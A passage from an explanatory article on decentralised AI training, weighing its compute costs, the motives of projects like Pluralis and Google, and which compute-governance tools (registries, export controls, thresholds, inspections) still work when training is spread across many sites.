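times as much compute as a centralised one. For 10,000 groups, that is about six times as much. This is a long extrapolation, and it may be too pessimistic, since Google's 2026 version lost almost nothing in test scores with eight groups.

Decentralised networks may be able to skip the largest part of training by starting with a downloadable model and improving it by reinforcement learning, in which scattered machines generate answers and send them in for scoring. This needs much less communication. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025 with more than 800 machines, but Kryś and colleagues note that it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They are unsure whether the decentralised method caused this.

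### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters of decentralised training mainly want to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Universities, small firms and individuals could together train a model that none of them could afford alone. Kryś and colleagues add that owners of private data, such as car sensor readings or video recordings, could train on it without handing it to a central company. Countries could also train a model together while keeping their data at home.

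Pluralis also wants contributors to own what they train. If nobody holds the complete model, nobody can sell it alone, so the income could go to the people who supplied the chips. That would give them a better reason to take part than volunteers have. But Pluralis's servers saved the model's progress during the 2026 run, so contributors still had to trust the company.

Google's interest is more practical. Its method can use spare chips wherever they are and combine older chips with newer ones, which keeps expensive hardware useful for longer.

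These benefits are real, and they currently bring little added danger because the models are far behind ones that anyone can already download. The worry is that a future network could have a much more capable model and nobody in charge. Kryś and colleagues point out that a government would then have no obvious person to hold responsible or to order to shut the network down.

Today's networks still rely on identifiable companies. Pluralis runs the program that decides which machines may join, and participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through Cloudflare, a large internet company. Both projects also recruited in public, so a government could have learned of them without any tracking. It could require the organisers to report runs above a threshold, as it requires other developers to.

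### Which tools still work

| Tool | One company linking large sites | Many small owners pooling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power surveys | Find the buildings but may miss the links | Find very little |
| Cluster thresholds | Work if linked sites count together | Miss most owners |
| Reports of training runs | Work, since the total is the same | Need an identifiable organiser |
| Chip registry | Works | Works for data center chips, not gaming cards |
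| Export controls | Work | Work for the chips they cover |
| Whistleblowers and inspections | Work | Work, but participants may be in many countries |

Training across many sites most weakens cluster thresholds that depend on network speed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, covered clusters that could do more than 10^20 operations a second and had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, as Ansari recounts. Google trained one model across four regions over links at least 20 times slower than that. The November 2026 rule on rented chips has a better test because it counts linked buildings together, but officials still need to know that the buildings are working together.

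Cloud providers have a similar difficulty. Ansari notes that software for recognising training from power use and network traffic becomes less accurate when a customer splits the work between several providers.

Spreading training over many sites weakens chip registries and export controls less, because low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs and may even increase it by making training less efficient. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to stay important. They suggest extending them to memory speed and the equipment that links chips inside a server, which each group of chips still needs. A registry should add up each owner's chips across all sites and keep listing older chips, since they can now work alongside new ones.

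More sites also mean more people who know about the work and more places to inspect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could exceed compute thresholds by spreading training over many sites, at extra cost, but that chip tracking, whistleblowing and inspections together would restore much of the oversight.

Gaming cards are the main gap in a registry, but registering them would affect millions of private owners and, for now, achieve very little. At the speed of Pluralis's 2026 run, a network would need about 360 years to do 10^26 operations. If such networks grew 20-fold a year, the time needed would fall to less than a year by the summer of 2028. Governments can therefore leave gaming cards out of the registry for now, but they should watch how fast the public networks grow, which takes little effort because the organisers publish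 the figures.
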